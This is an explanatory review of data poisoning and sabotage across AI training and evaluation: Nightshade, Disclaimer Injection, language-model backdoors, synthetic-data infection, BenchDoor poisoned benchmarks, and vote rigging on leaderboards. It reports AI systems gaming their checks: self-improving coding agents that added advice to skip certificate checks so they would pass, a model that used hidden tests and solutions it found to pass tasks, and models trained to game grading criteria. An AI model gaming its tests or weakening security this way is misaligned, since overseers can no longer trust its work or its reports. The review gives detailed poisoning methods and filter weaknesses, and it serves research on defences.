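Suppose the aim is to make a generator draw cats when people ask for dogs. The tool picks captions that are strongly about dogs, and has an open-source generator draw a set of typical cats, called anchors. It then takes a real photograph of a dog for each caption and alters it until its features resemble those of an anchor. In symbols, it looks for the perturbation δ that

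minimises ‖F(x + δ) − F(xₐ)‖², with a perceived change of at most p.

Here x is the photograph of the dog, xₐ is the anchor, and F is the part of the generator that turns a picture into features. The limit p applies to a measure of how different two pictures look to people. A person sees a dog with a matching caption, but a generator that trains on the poisoned picture receives the features of a cat. Making one poisoned picture took an average of 94 seconds on a graphics card.

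The choice of anchors makes each poisoned picture more effective. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in pose, background and lighting, so the changes they make to a model's parameters partly cancel out. The anchors are all typical generated pictures of cats, so the poisoned pictures push the parameters in much the same direction. Shan and colleagues needed about 800 pictures when they used Glaze's method for the same purpose.

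With Nightshade, 50 pictures made 70% to 80% of the generated images fail, and 200 raised the failure rate above 84% on all four generators tested. These results date from 2023 and 2024, and one of the models attacked was Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest in a popular open series.

Three of the four generators were pretrained and had already learned from an average of 986,000 clean pictures related to each concept. Just 100 or 200 poisoned pictures could still outweigh these because the researchers were updating the models with 100,000 new pictures, and the poison competed mainly with the clean pictures in the update. A typical concept makes up 0.1% of the pictures, so an update of that size contains only about 100 pictures of dogs. Adding 100 poisoned pictures would make half the dog pictures poisoned.

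The generator trained from scratch gives a better idea of what it would take to poison a large model from the start of training. For that generator, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of related clean ones, and averaged 2% of it. If that ratio held for a concept with 986,000 related pictures, a poisoner would need about 20,000 poisoned ones. That is far more than a single artist could produce, but a large group could manage it if they agreed on a concept.

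Further training on clean data repaired little of the damage. One model whose training data included 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

The damage also spread to related concepts. Shan and colleagues added 200 poisoned pictures for a single concept to Stable Diffusion XL's training data and measured how often the model failed on other concepts, grouped by how close its text encoder placed them to the poisoned one. The failure rate was 94% for the five closest concepts, such as "puppy" when the target was "dog", 79% for the next 13, and 36% for the 52 after that. For the remaining 1,929 it was 5%, no worse than in an unpoisoned model. Poisoning an art style also spoiled requests that named only an artist known for that style. It is therefore hard for users to avoid the damage by rewording a request, or for a poisoner to confine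 it to one word.

Attacking many concepts at once damaged the whole model, but still required a high poisoning rate. With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse on two standard measures than a generator from 2017. That took 100 poisoned pictures per concept, or 25,000 in all, a fifth of the pictures in the update. Similar damage to the generator trained from scratch took 50,000 poisoned pictures, about 5% of its data.

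The attack does not depend on knowing the victim's model. When the poisoner computed the perturbations with one generator and the victim trained another, 200 pictures produced failure rates between 72% and 90%, compared with 87% to 96% when both used the same generator.

Shan and colleagues tested several filters that a model trainer could use against Nightshade. One discarded pictures with an unusually high loss, and another discarded pictures whose captions seemed not to match. Each caught only 47% of the Nightshade pictures and also discarded 10% of the clean ones. The attack's success rate fell by less than five percentage points, because the roughly 160 of 300 poisoned pictures that remained were still enough. Replacing all the captions with automatically written ones barely helped, since the captioning program also recognised dogs in the pictures. The researchers left open whether a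 filter built to process pictures the way the generator does would work better.

The experiments did not include a victim who tests the model before release, and such testing is probably a careful developer's best defence. A developer who asks for a dog and gets a cat will know that something is wrong and can go back to the previous version of the model, losing one update. A saboteur would do better to choose a concept that few people check. There are plenty of these, because over 92% of the concepts in a collection of 600 million pictures each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. But the researchers' measurements of spread covered about 2,000 concepts with an automatic classifier, and a developer could run the same kind of check on every update.

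### Warnings in fine-tuning text

Text can't be perturbed too faintly to see, because any change alters its characters or words. Older methods for protecting text replace or alter a few words, but current language models learn from the result almost as well as before. In *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, Zhang and Sun (2026) tried a much more visible method, which they call Disclaimer Injection. They put a short, stern safety warning before every question in a set of training questions and answers. The warning is unrelated to the question, and a human reader can skip it.

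They used the altered data to fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular task. They then tested the fine-tuned model on ordinary questions without warnings, and another model judged whether each answer was factually correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four question-answering benchmarks.

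| Benchmark | Unaltered data | Two older methods | Disclaimer Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.39 | 62.02 and 61.44 | 38.41 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.97 | 58.15 and 58.03 | 41.46 |
| FreshQA | 39.68 | 39.27 and 38.70 | 4.01 |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.30 | 56.51 and 50.23 | 26.53 |

The paper's text gives the drop in accuracy on HotpotQA as 65%, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original accuracy, the drop is 39%.

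Zhang and Sun attribute the effect to alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to be careful with sensitive ones. Aligned models process hazardous requests differently from ordinary questions, and a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy. According to Zhang and Sun, the warnings cause the model to process ordinary questions as hazardous during training, and it continues to do so afterwards.

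To test this, they skipped one layer of the network at a time and measured how much the model's predicted next words changed. Some layers that hardly mattered in a normally fine-tuned model had a clear effect in the poisoned one. When they moved those layers from the poisoned model into the normal one, the normal model also failed on the training task, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed largely the same. This is good evidence that the damage is in those layers, but weaker evidence that their function is alignment.

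Another of their results complicates the explanation. They trained a version of the model before alignment and then aligned it, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA still fell, from 56.51% with unaltered data to 29.14%. Perhaps the later alignment training gave the warnings their effect. Much of the damage may also have a simpler cause, such as the mismatch between training questions that all begin with a warning and test questions that never do. Comparing the warnings with neutral sentences of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

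The method was otherwise fairly robust. Changing the fine-tuning technique made little difference, and the effect was similar on models from other families and on a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. When Zhang and Sun had a language model paraphrase the training data, the results changed by less than 3%. But they had told it to preserve the meaning of each example, and a trainer suspicious of the warnings would want to delete them instead.

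The victim in these experiments is rather careless. Every training question had a warning in front of it, so anyone who read a page of the data would have seen the problem, and a test before release would have shown the low scores. The trainer also had no other data to mix in. The attack is still plausible against a small company that buys a fine-tuning set from one supplier and never looks inside. Fine-tuning sets are often small enough to come entirely from one supplier, while the data for a large image generator rarely does.

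The researchers acknowledge that somebody could repurpose the technique for data poisoning or sabotage. Promptfoo's *Alignment Override Unlearnable Data*, an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, describes it as a way to "sabotage LLM training pipelines". The entry's catalogue number is the company's own, not one from the official public list of software flaws, and the entry documents no independent reproduction. It advises trainers to filter out warnings that do not fit their context, which seems sensible. It also suggests starting from models without alignment, because it holds that the attack relies entirely on alignment, but the TruthfulQA result gives little reason to expect that to help.

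### Backdoors and clean data

People who design poison as an attack usually want a backdoor rather than a general decline in performance, and clean data affects the two very differently. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. According to the summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), about 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data there was.

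If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to create a backdoor, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of the danger. A set of 250 documents makes up 0.025% of a collection of a million and 0.000025% of a collection of a billion, and one person could write them all. Adding more sources would then protect a trainer very little, and an ordinary test before release would not reveal the backdoor. Filtering is the remaining defence. The figure of 250 counts only documents that get into training, so a saboteur who expects filters to remove nine-tenths of the poison would have to plant 2,500.

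This result may not apply to every kind of training. Clarke and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Rando and Tramèr on the stage in which developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. Poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data at that stage failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests.

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for 5,000 prompts that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, it never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model answered in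 German to 72% of prompts with the chosen name and to none of the others.

Longer training does not explain this. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture took, and it never answered in German. When they used twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the model answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned.

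That experiment depends on a known but peculiar effect, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it, so the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In one test, 600 examples that paired a first name with outdated bird names made a model sound like somebody from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with that first name. When the researchers added 20,000 examples of current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%. In another test, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 digits that had a mark in one corner and a false label. The mark misled the classifier on 9.8% of test digits from classes they had not poisoned, and on 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the mark.

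The effect also appeared with a trait that matters for safety, gaming the criteria used to grade a model's work. The poisoned examples showed this behavior under an instruction that encouraged it. A model fine-tuned only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When the poisoned examples were a fifth of the data and the rest showed good answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate was 15.7% under the instruction that encouraged gaming but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

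The likely reason is that clean data shows the model what to blame. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so training can connect the German trait with either. If it connects the trait with the task, nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the trait that a model shows when it meets the trigger is

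L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ].

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean data is to the poisoned data, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (just like it). The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data. It rises to about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at about 0.03 with any amount of unrelated clean data.

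The formula fits the general pattern of the results, but it cannot explain why one of the two language models learned the German trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also does not account for the training algorithm, although the effect on German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the usual algorithm with a simpler one.

The kind of data a trainer mixes in therefore matters as much as the amount. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers. For the model that gamed its grading, a common set of general instructions raised misaligned answers from 6.7% to 9.7%. A developer who gathers thousands of examples of one task from many contributors creates nearly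 the conditions under which the effect is strongest. Testing each contributor's data separately exposed Yu and Sakuma's perturbed pictures, but it could make this kind of poison look harmless.

The experiments used two small language models, and nearly all of the main results came from a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The team did not test the effect in pretraining. A saboteur needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which for one of the models was about 500 alongside 100,000 clean ones. When poisoned examples became so rare that a typical training batch contained none, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

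### Poison that arrives through other models

Developers increasingly train language models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that model was trained on poisoned data, it might pass the poison on. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a range of existing attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model. The attacks usually worked well on the model itself. But when the researchers asked it general questions and collected the answers, at most 1.1% contained the planted message, and for most attacks the share was below 0.5%.

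Synthetic data unintentionally filters out much ordinary poison because poison usually concerns a narrow subject. An attacker may want a model to praise a certain politician, but few people building a general training set ask about that politician. Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million questions in three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of the questions in any dataset concerned the subjects of their attacks. A higher poisoning rate would not help the attacker, who has no control over the questions.

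The researchers then designed the Virus Infection Attack (VIA) to get round this. It inserts the message into ordinary answers on other subjects, instead of adding separate poisoned examples, so the model learns to bring it up whatever the question. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the most effective version put the message into 62% to 88% of the synthetic answers, depending on the message. According to Liang and colleagues, models trained on those answers showed the attacker's behaviour about as often as the original poisoned model did.

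If a model praised the same politician in most of its answers about unrelated things, anyone who read twenty of them would notice. An attacker can make VIA less conspicuous, but the message then spreads less. When a language model wrote linking text around the message to help it fit in, the share of synthetic answers that contained the message fell to between 14% and 58%. A filter that looks for sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87.2% of messages inserted at random places, but only 29.2% of those inserted at better-chosen places with linking text. In both cases it also flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

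The set-up also favoured the attacker because the questions used to produce the synthetic data came from the same public datasets as the poisoned model's training data, although from different parts of them. A developer using its own questions might see less spread.

Poisoning a model that acts on a computer can cause harm beyond wrong or biased answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes poisoning attacks on the post-training of coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. The poison can come in a dataset or in a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters that other developers build on. Either can let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine (remote code execution).

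A poisoned checkpoint gets around two precautions that careful developers take. It contains no text to filter, and its backdoor is already in place when the developer adds clean data. Developers can still test the agent, but tests of whether it writes good code are unlikely to include the trigger. Training agents also creates a new route for poisoned data, because developers often use recordings of other agents working on live websites. Anyone who controls a page that a recorded agent visits can influence the training data without access to the developer's files.

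### How evenly attacks succeed

Most of these results are averages, which can make an attack look more dependable than it is. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that aim to make a classifier mistake one particular picture for a class the attacker chooses, without changing its other predictions. They took 100 test pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to have each one classified as each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 attacks, they perturbed 1% of the training set, or 500 pictures, and trained eight networks from different random starting points.

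The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but the outcome depended heavily on the picture. Of the attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight networks, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of cases.

Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict which pictures would resist poisoning without running an attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and checked after each of 40 training passes whether the network classified the picture correctly. They used the share of correct answers across all 4,000 checks as a measure of how secure the picture is. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A picture whose classification keeps changing during training is already close to the border between two classes, so a little poison can push it across.

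The difference was even larger with another type of network, where one attack always succeeded on the least secure pictures but succeeded on the most secure ones 9.4% of the time for one wrong class and 21.9% for another. Smaller amounts of poison also widened the gap. For pictures of dogs, 1% poison worked almost every time on both groups, but 0.1% worked on 26.3% of the most secure pictures and 66.2% of the least secure. The measure failed on a harder dataset with 200 classes, where the least secure pictures were sometimes the most difficult to poison. The researchers attributed this to networks that had not learned the task well enough for their changes of answer to mean much.

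In these experiments, the victim did not filter the data, and the attacker knew the clean training set, the type of network and how the victim would train it. Few outsiders would know that much. Xu and colleagues note that earlier tests of such attacks found a severe drop in success when the attacker had to work with a surrogate model. Nightshade's success fell much less in the same situation, perhaps because it was designed to corrupt a whole concept rather than cause one exact mistake about one picture.

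Xu and colleagues report similar unevenness in generative models. How much this unevenness protects a developer depends on what the saboteur wants. A saboteur who needs a face-recognition system to mistake one particular person for another may find that the person's photograph is resistant, but one who only wants to embarrass a competitor can look for the most vulnerable examples to attack.

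## Experiments on benchmarks and leaderboards

A saboteur who wants to embarrass a competitor can also tamper with the benchmark that ranks the competitor's model instead of the model itself. The four main ways to do this are changing the reference answers, leaking test items into training data, poisoning the training data that comes with the benchmark, and manipulating the ranking directly.

Protective poisoning techniques such as unlearnable examples and backdoors work on a benchmark's training set as they do on any other. Other attacks on benchmarks and leaderboards generally don't use them. Changing reference answers requires no perturbation, leaking a test puts unaltered test items into training data, and manipulating a ranking mostly means casting dishonest votes. These attacks share with protective poisoning only the principle of changing data that other people trust. However, researchers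 have also perturbed test questions and planted backdoors in test sets.

### Changed answers and changed questions

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which model A answers 800 correctly and model B 780. A saboteur picks 11 questions that A gets right and B gets wrong, and changes the reference answer on each from A's answer to B's. A's score falls to 789 and B's rises to 791, so changing 1.1% of the answer key reverses the ranking. Each change closes the gap by two marks, so the number of changes needed is just over half of A's lead.

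Random errors are far less dangerous than deliberate ones. Suppose that the questions have four options, that only model A gets 120 of them right and only model B gets another 100 right, and that each error replaces the correct answer with a random wrong one. For 11 such errors to put B ahead, almost every one would have to fall on a question that only A got right and also match B's answer. The chance of that is less than one in a trillion. Even 100 random errors would reverse the ranking less than 1% of the time, because most of them would take a mark from both models or from neither. The rate of ordinary errors in a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the harm a few deliberate ones could do.

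The saboteur has to know how both models answer each question, which is easy if the test is public and anyone can run the models. Getting people to use the altered answer key is harder, because anyone with an older copy can compare the two. A saboteur who creates the benchmark avoids that problem, but an expert who checked the 11 questions would still find that the answers are wrong.

In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions but kept the answers the same, looking for small changes that would make one chosen model fail while two others still answered correctly. Their method comes closest to using a protective perturbation on a test.

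The researchers used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before the attack, Qwen2-7B scored 74%, Llama-3.1-8B 69% and Mistral-7B 59%. When the researchers swapped words to lower Mistral's score, it fell to 46%, while Qwen stayed at 74% and Llama rose to 71%. When they targeted Qwen, its score fell to 47% and Mistral's fell to 51%, so Qwen, originally the best of the three, scored below Mistral, originally the worst. When the same word-swapping method did not have to spare the other models, it lowered all three scores. Changing single characters usually did less damage than changing words.

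Raising a model's score was harder than lowering it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a language model to rephrase questions in ways that favoured Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's score rose from 81% to 86%, but only when they gave almost no weight to keeping the other models' scores steady, and Llama's score fell by 16 points.

These attacks succeed partly because the researchers chose each change by its effect on the same models they then compared. They also had full access to the models' answer probabilities, and some of their results come from college chemistry questions alone. A changed word can also make a question actually harder, but if two models of similar size still answer it correctly, the question probably still makes sense.

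### Leaked test items

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a leaked test can inflate a score, using part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 16.1%, not much above guessing. After a single training pass over the test items, it scored 47.5% on them. A saboteur could leak a test to make its scores worthless, or plant the test where a rival collects training data and later accuse the rival of cheating.

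A benchmark can leak into training data without any poisoning, but Cheng and colleagues used poisoning to detect such leaks. They replaced a tenth of the test items with items that contained a trigger and always had the same answer, whether or not it was correct. Llama-2 chose that answer 9.2% of the time before training on the test and 97.5% afterwards. CoProtector's watermark for program code works in the same way. A benchmark's makers can leave the marked items out of the score, but a developer who accidentally collects the test in a web crawl also collects the backdoor. This does little harm when the backdoor makes a model choose a certain option in a quiz, but the same method can implant more harmful behaviour.

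### BenchDoor

An ordinary backdoor is hard to notice, but it gives nobody a reason to use the poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) adds an incentive for developers, because training on its poisoned data also raises a model's score on a benchmark.

They tested five scenarios. In one, the attacker poisons only the training data, which may come with the benchmark or separately, and the developer tests the model on a clean benchmark. In three others, the attacker poisons the test set and the developer breaks the usual rule by training on it. These three differ in whether the developer uses the test items as they are, has a language model rewrite them first, or has them rewritten and then discards any that still closely resemble the originals. In the fifth, the attacker controls both the training and the test data, and the developer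 properly keeps them apart.

The three tasks were MMLU, TweetEval (classifying tweets as positive, neutral or negative) and FalseReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The backdoors made the model choose the first option on MMLU, label a text negative on TweetEval, or refuse a harmless request on FalseReject. The trigger was a formatting detail for MMLU and a particular subject for the other two. Poisoning rates were 5% for MMLU, 10% for TweetEval and 2% for FalseReject, or between 266 and 1,000 poisoned examples. The models were Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, which have about 3 and 4 billion parameters.

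The table gives the gain in benchmark score in percentage points, followed by the attack success rate in per cent on new inputs containing the trigger.

| Task | Poisoned data | Qwen: gain | Qwen: attack success | Gemma: gain | Gemma: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Training data only | 2.28 | 95.80 | 3.60 | 100.00 |
| MMLU | Test items, used directly | 40.28 | 89.40 | 46.02 | 99.80 |
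| MMLU | Test items, rewritten | 35.38 | 99.40 | 39.54 | 99.60 |
| MMLU | Test items, rewritten and filtered | 34.84 | 99.40 | 39.48 | 99.00 |
| MMLU | Attacker controls training and test data | 36.42 | 99.20 | 43.76 | 100.00 |
| TweetEval | Training data only | 17.36 | 99.67 | 20.56 | 100.00 |
| TweetEval | Test items, used directly | 49.48 | 100.00 | 53.24 | 100.00 |
| TweetEval | Test items, rewritten | 32.56 | 100.00 | 42.76 | 100.00 |
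| TweetEval | Test items, rewritten and filtered | 30.00 | 100.00 | 42.12 | 100.00 |
| TweetEval | Attacker controls training and test data | 41.87 | 100.00 | 46.76 | 100.00 |
| FalseReject | Training data only | 37.26 | 91.67 | 36.42 | 99.67 |
| FalseReject | Test items, used directly | 22.08 | 87.33 | 19.44 | 99.67 |
| FalseReject | Test items, rewritten | 20.16 | 94.33 | 19.16 | 100.00 |
| FalseReject | Test items, rewritten and filtered | 20.48 | 90.33 | 17.48 | 100.00 |
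| FalseReject | Attacker controls training and test data | 29.88 | 82.33 | 14.76 | 96.67 |

All 30 combinations raised the score and planted the backdoor, with attack success rates between 82.33% and 100%. But the score gains have different causes, and some would tempt a careful developer more than others.

When the test is clean, the gain comes from the good examples that make up most of the data. Wu and colleagues found that this gain shrank as they added more poison, so a clean dataset of the same kind would probably do a little better. The attacker is relying on the developer not having one. This is still the most worrying scenario for an honest developer, because the improvement they see is real.

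When the developer trains on the test, most of the gain in score comes from memorisation, and the altered answers add to that gain. Before any such training, Qwen scored 56.48% on the clean TweetEval test and 50.48% on the poisoned one, and Gemma scored 52.04% and 46.76%. Both drops are close to what would be expected if the models got every item in the poisoned tenth of the test wrong. A model that always gave the true answer could not score above 90% on the poisoned test, but the backdoored models scored 99.96% and 100%. A benchmark poisoned in this way therefore gives backdoored models an advantage over clean ones.

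When the attacker controlled both the training and test sets, the gain on MMLU and TweetEval came from a shortcut. The instruction before each question was worded in several ways, and the wording indicated the correct answer. The models learned this pattern from the training set and used it on the test. Qwen's score on MMLU rose from 62.76% to 99.18%, which is suspiciously high for a model with 3 billion parameters. An attacker could presumably get a more believable gain by putting the shortcut in fewer questions, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

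The amount of poison needed depended on how it entered the training data. On TweetEval, 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 gave a success rate of at least 99% when the attacker supplied the training data. When the developer trained on the test set or rewritten versions of it, the rate stayed below 8% even with 200 poisoned examples. Those examples were repeats or rewrites of a much smaller number of poisoned test items, so they probably covered too little of the subject for the model to generalise. At a 10% poisoning rate, the difference disappeared.

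Wu and colleagues had three commercial language models rewrite poisoned MMLU questions. The rewriting removed all of the rare words used as triggers and almost all of the invisible characters. Triggers in the layout or meaning of a question survived in more than 99% of cases, since a good paraphrase preserves both. Discarding rewritten items that resembled the originals didn't help, because that kind of filter detects copies of test items, not poison.

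The researchers also tried two standard filters for poisoned data. One used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to find inputs that were unusually hard to predict. The other flagged examples on which the model still had a high loss after training. With false alarms limited to 5%, the GPT-2 filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other tasks. The loss filter also missed nearly all the poisoned examples.

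Both filters tended to rate poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. A common measure of such a filter is the chance that it rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The loss filter scored 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two tasks, because the poisoned examples nearly always had a lower loss than the clean ones. Reversing this filter would raise those scores to 0.971 and 1.000, which is almost perfect separation. Reversing the GPT-2 filter would give only about 0.59 on MMLU but more than 0.90 on the other two tasks.

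Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction, by removing low-loss examples, may help. This is plausible because a backdoor is a simple rule that a model learns quickly, and error-minimising noise lowers the loss by design. But easy clean examples also have a low loss, and the trainer would have to train a model on the poison before using the filter. The GPT-2 result on TweetEval may also be partly an accident of the experiment. The clean examples were real tweets, while the poisoned ones came from a pool of generated texts, so the filter may have been separating human writing from machine writing.

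BenchDoor was much less effective in preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate was 30% for one model and 7% for another. Both models had learned to favour the poisoned answer in more than 98% of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom produced such answers to new requests. This fits the earlier finding that backdoors are hard to plant through preference data.

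Each of the 30 combinations was tested with a single training run, so there is no measure of how much the figures would vary between runs. The attack also matters only if developers adopt the dataset, and the experiments did not measure whether these gains would lead them to do so. A developer might care more about who published it.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A poisoned benchmark can also do damage without changing a model's parameters. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, including its instructions and tools. Some experimental agents improve themselves by attempting a benchmark, studying their failures and rewriting their own instructions or tools. The benchmark then serves the same purpose as training data, although poisoning it is not data poisoning in the strict sense because the model stays the same.

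In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno gave three such agents a poisoned benchmark. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that reinserts its own backdoor whenever somebody rebuilds it from clean code.

In each of the main benchmark's five tasks, an agent had to write a program that fetched something over a secure web connection. Such a program normally checks the website's certificate, a digital proof of identity, so that nobody can impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. The test servers' certificates would fail this check, so an agent could pass only by writing a program that skipped it. A clean version of the benchmark had the same tasks but valid certificates.

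The Darwin Gödel Machine, the first agent the researchers tried, writes new tools for itself. Its instructions are to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced a tool that could carry the flaw. The researchers had to rewrite the prompt it uses to diagnose its failures so that the prompt encouraged tools for producing reusable code. An attacker who supplied only the benchmark could not have changed that prompt, so the result shows a weakness in a modified agent, not in the original.

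Even then, the outcome depended on the agent's language model. The researchers gave each evolved agent ten ordinary web-fetching tasks, three times each, and nothing in the tasks suggested skipping the check. With Qwen3.5-397B, all 30 programs were insecure in both runs. With gpt-oss-120b, no programs were insecure, although in one run the agent had written an insecure tool that it never used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, no programs were insecure because the tools it wrote were safe by default.

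The other two agents needed no such change. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own instructions, and both added advice to turn off the certificate check. All 30 programs were then insecure in every poisoned run, with either Qwen or Sonnet in SICA and with Sonnet in Hyperagents. Sonnet's good behaviour in the first agent therefore did not carry over to these two. In the reported runs, no agent trained on the clean benchmark wrote insecure programs.

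The flaw also appeared in larger tasks where the secure connection was only a detail, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's location. The contaminated agents wrote insecure programs in 13 to 15 of 15 attempts when the task mentioned the secure connection in words, and in 10 to 15 of 15 when only the web address showed it, while the original agents wrote none.

Roesner and Kohno then let one contaminated version of each agent continue improving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 programs were still insecure afterwards.

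| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Qwen | SICA, Qwen | Hyperagents, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to counter this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark didn't help because programs that skip the certificate check still pass it when the certificate is valid. The security benchmark did penalise the flaw, but its added task never mentioned a secure connection. The agents often solved that task without using the bad advice, so they had little reason to remove it. Only a benchmark that closely matched the poisoned one and penalised the flaw had a strong effect, and writing one requires knowing about the poison. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad advice. SICA kept a milder version,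 and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new safe one.

Reviews by other models gave uneven protection. SICA has a committee of three such reviewers, which approved the insecure advice as a way to improve the score. In the run with Sonnet, the agent itself described the change as bad security practice and proposed a milder version, but the committee only asked for simpler wording. The researchers then added a reviewer told to veto security problems. This reviewer approved the first change on the grounds that it applied only to testing, and half the programs were insecure. It rejected the next change, and all the programs were safe. A veto that ignored benchmark scores might work better, as might ordinary security scanning, since a program that never checks certificates is easy to spot.

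The attack failed in preliminary tests with three of the five kinds of flaw the researchers first tried, and it had little success with a fourth. The certificate flaw worked because the benchmark forced agents to use it, it broke nothing on ordinary tasks, and the models knew how to write it but normally avoided it. Using these criteria, the researchers designed another benchmark that led agents to skip the check on signed login data. The resulting programs were insecure in 43 of 48 attempts with the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA.

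All the tasks in these benchmarks pushed towards the same flaw. A saboteur would most likely hide a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of ordinary ones to get them past a reader, and nobody yet knows whether that would have the same effect. The three agents are also research systems, and Roesner and Kohno knew of no production software that came from them.

The experiments also revealed an accidental leak. Sonnet found the hidden tests and model solutions in the history of the files it was working on and used them to pass. The researchers removed that history before their main runs and reported the problem to the developers of Hyperagents, who confirmed it.

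### Manipulated votes

Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a score that fits the votes as well as possible. If models A and B have scores a and b, the formula it uses, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that A beats B at

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

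Fitting these scores to the votes is a small-scale form of training, with one parameter per model, and a dishonest vote acts like a mislabeled training example. Dishonest voting does not involve the protective tools.

An attacker who wants to rig votes between anonymous models must first identify them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a chosen model can be identified more than 95% of the time from which words each answer contains and how often. In the paper's simulations of dishonest voting on past data, it took 696 votes to move one model from second place to first, and 3,127 to move another from fifth to first. The simulated attacker voted only when the chosen model seemed to be present, so these campaigns needed about 45,000 and 206,000 requests to the site, respectively.

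That gives a site a chance to notice the manipulation. Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people could vote and screened for bots and malicious users. Its developers worked with the researchers on further measures, including logins. The developers said at the time that they knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the ranking.

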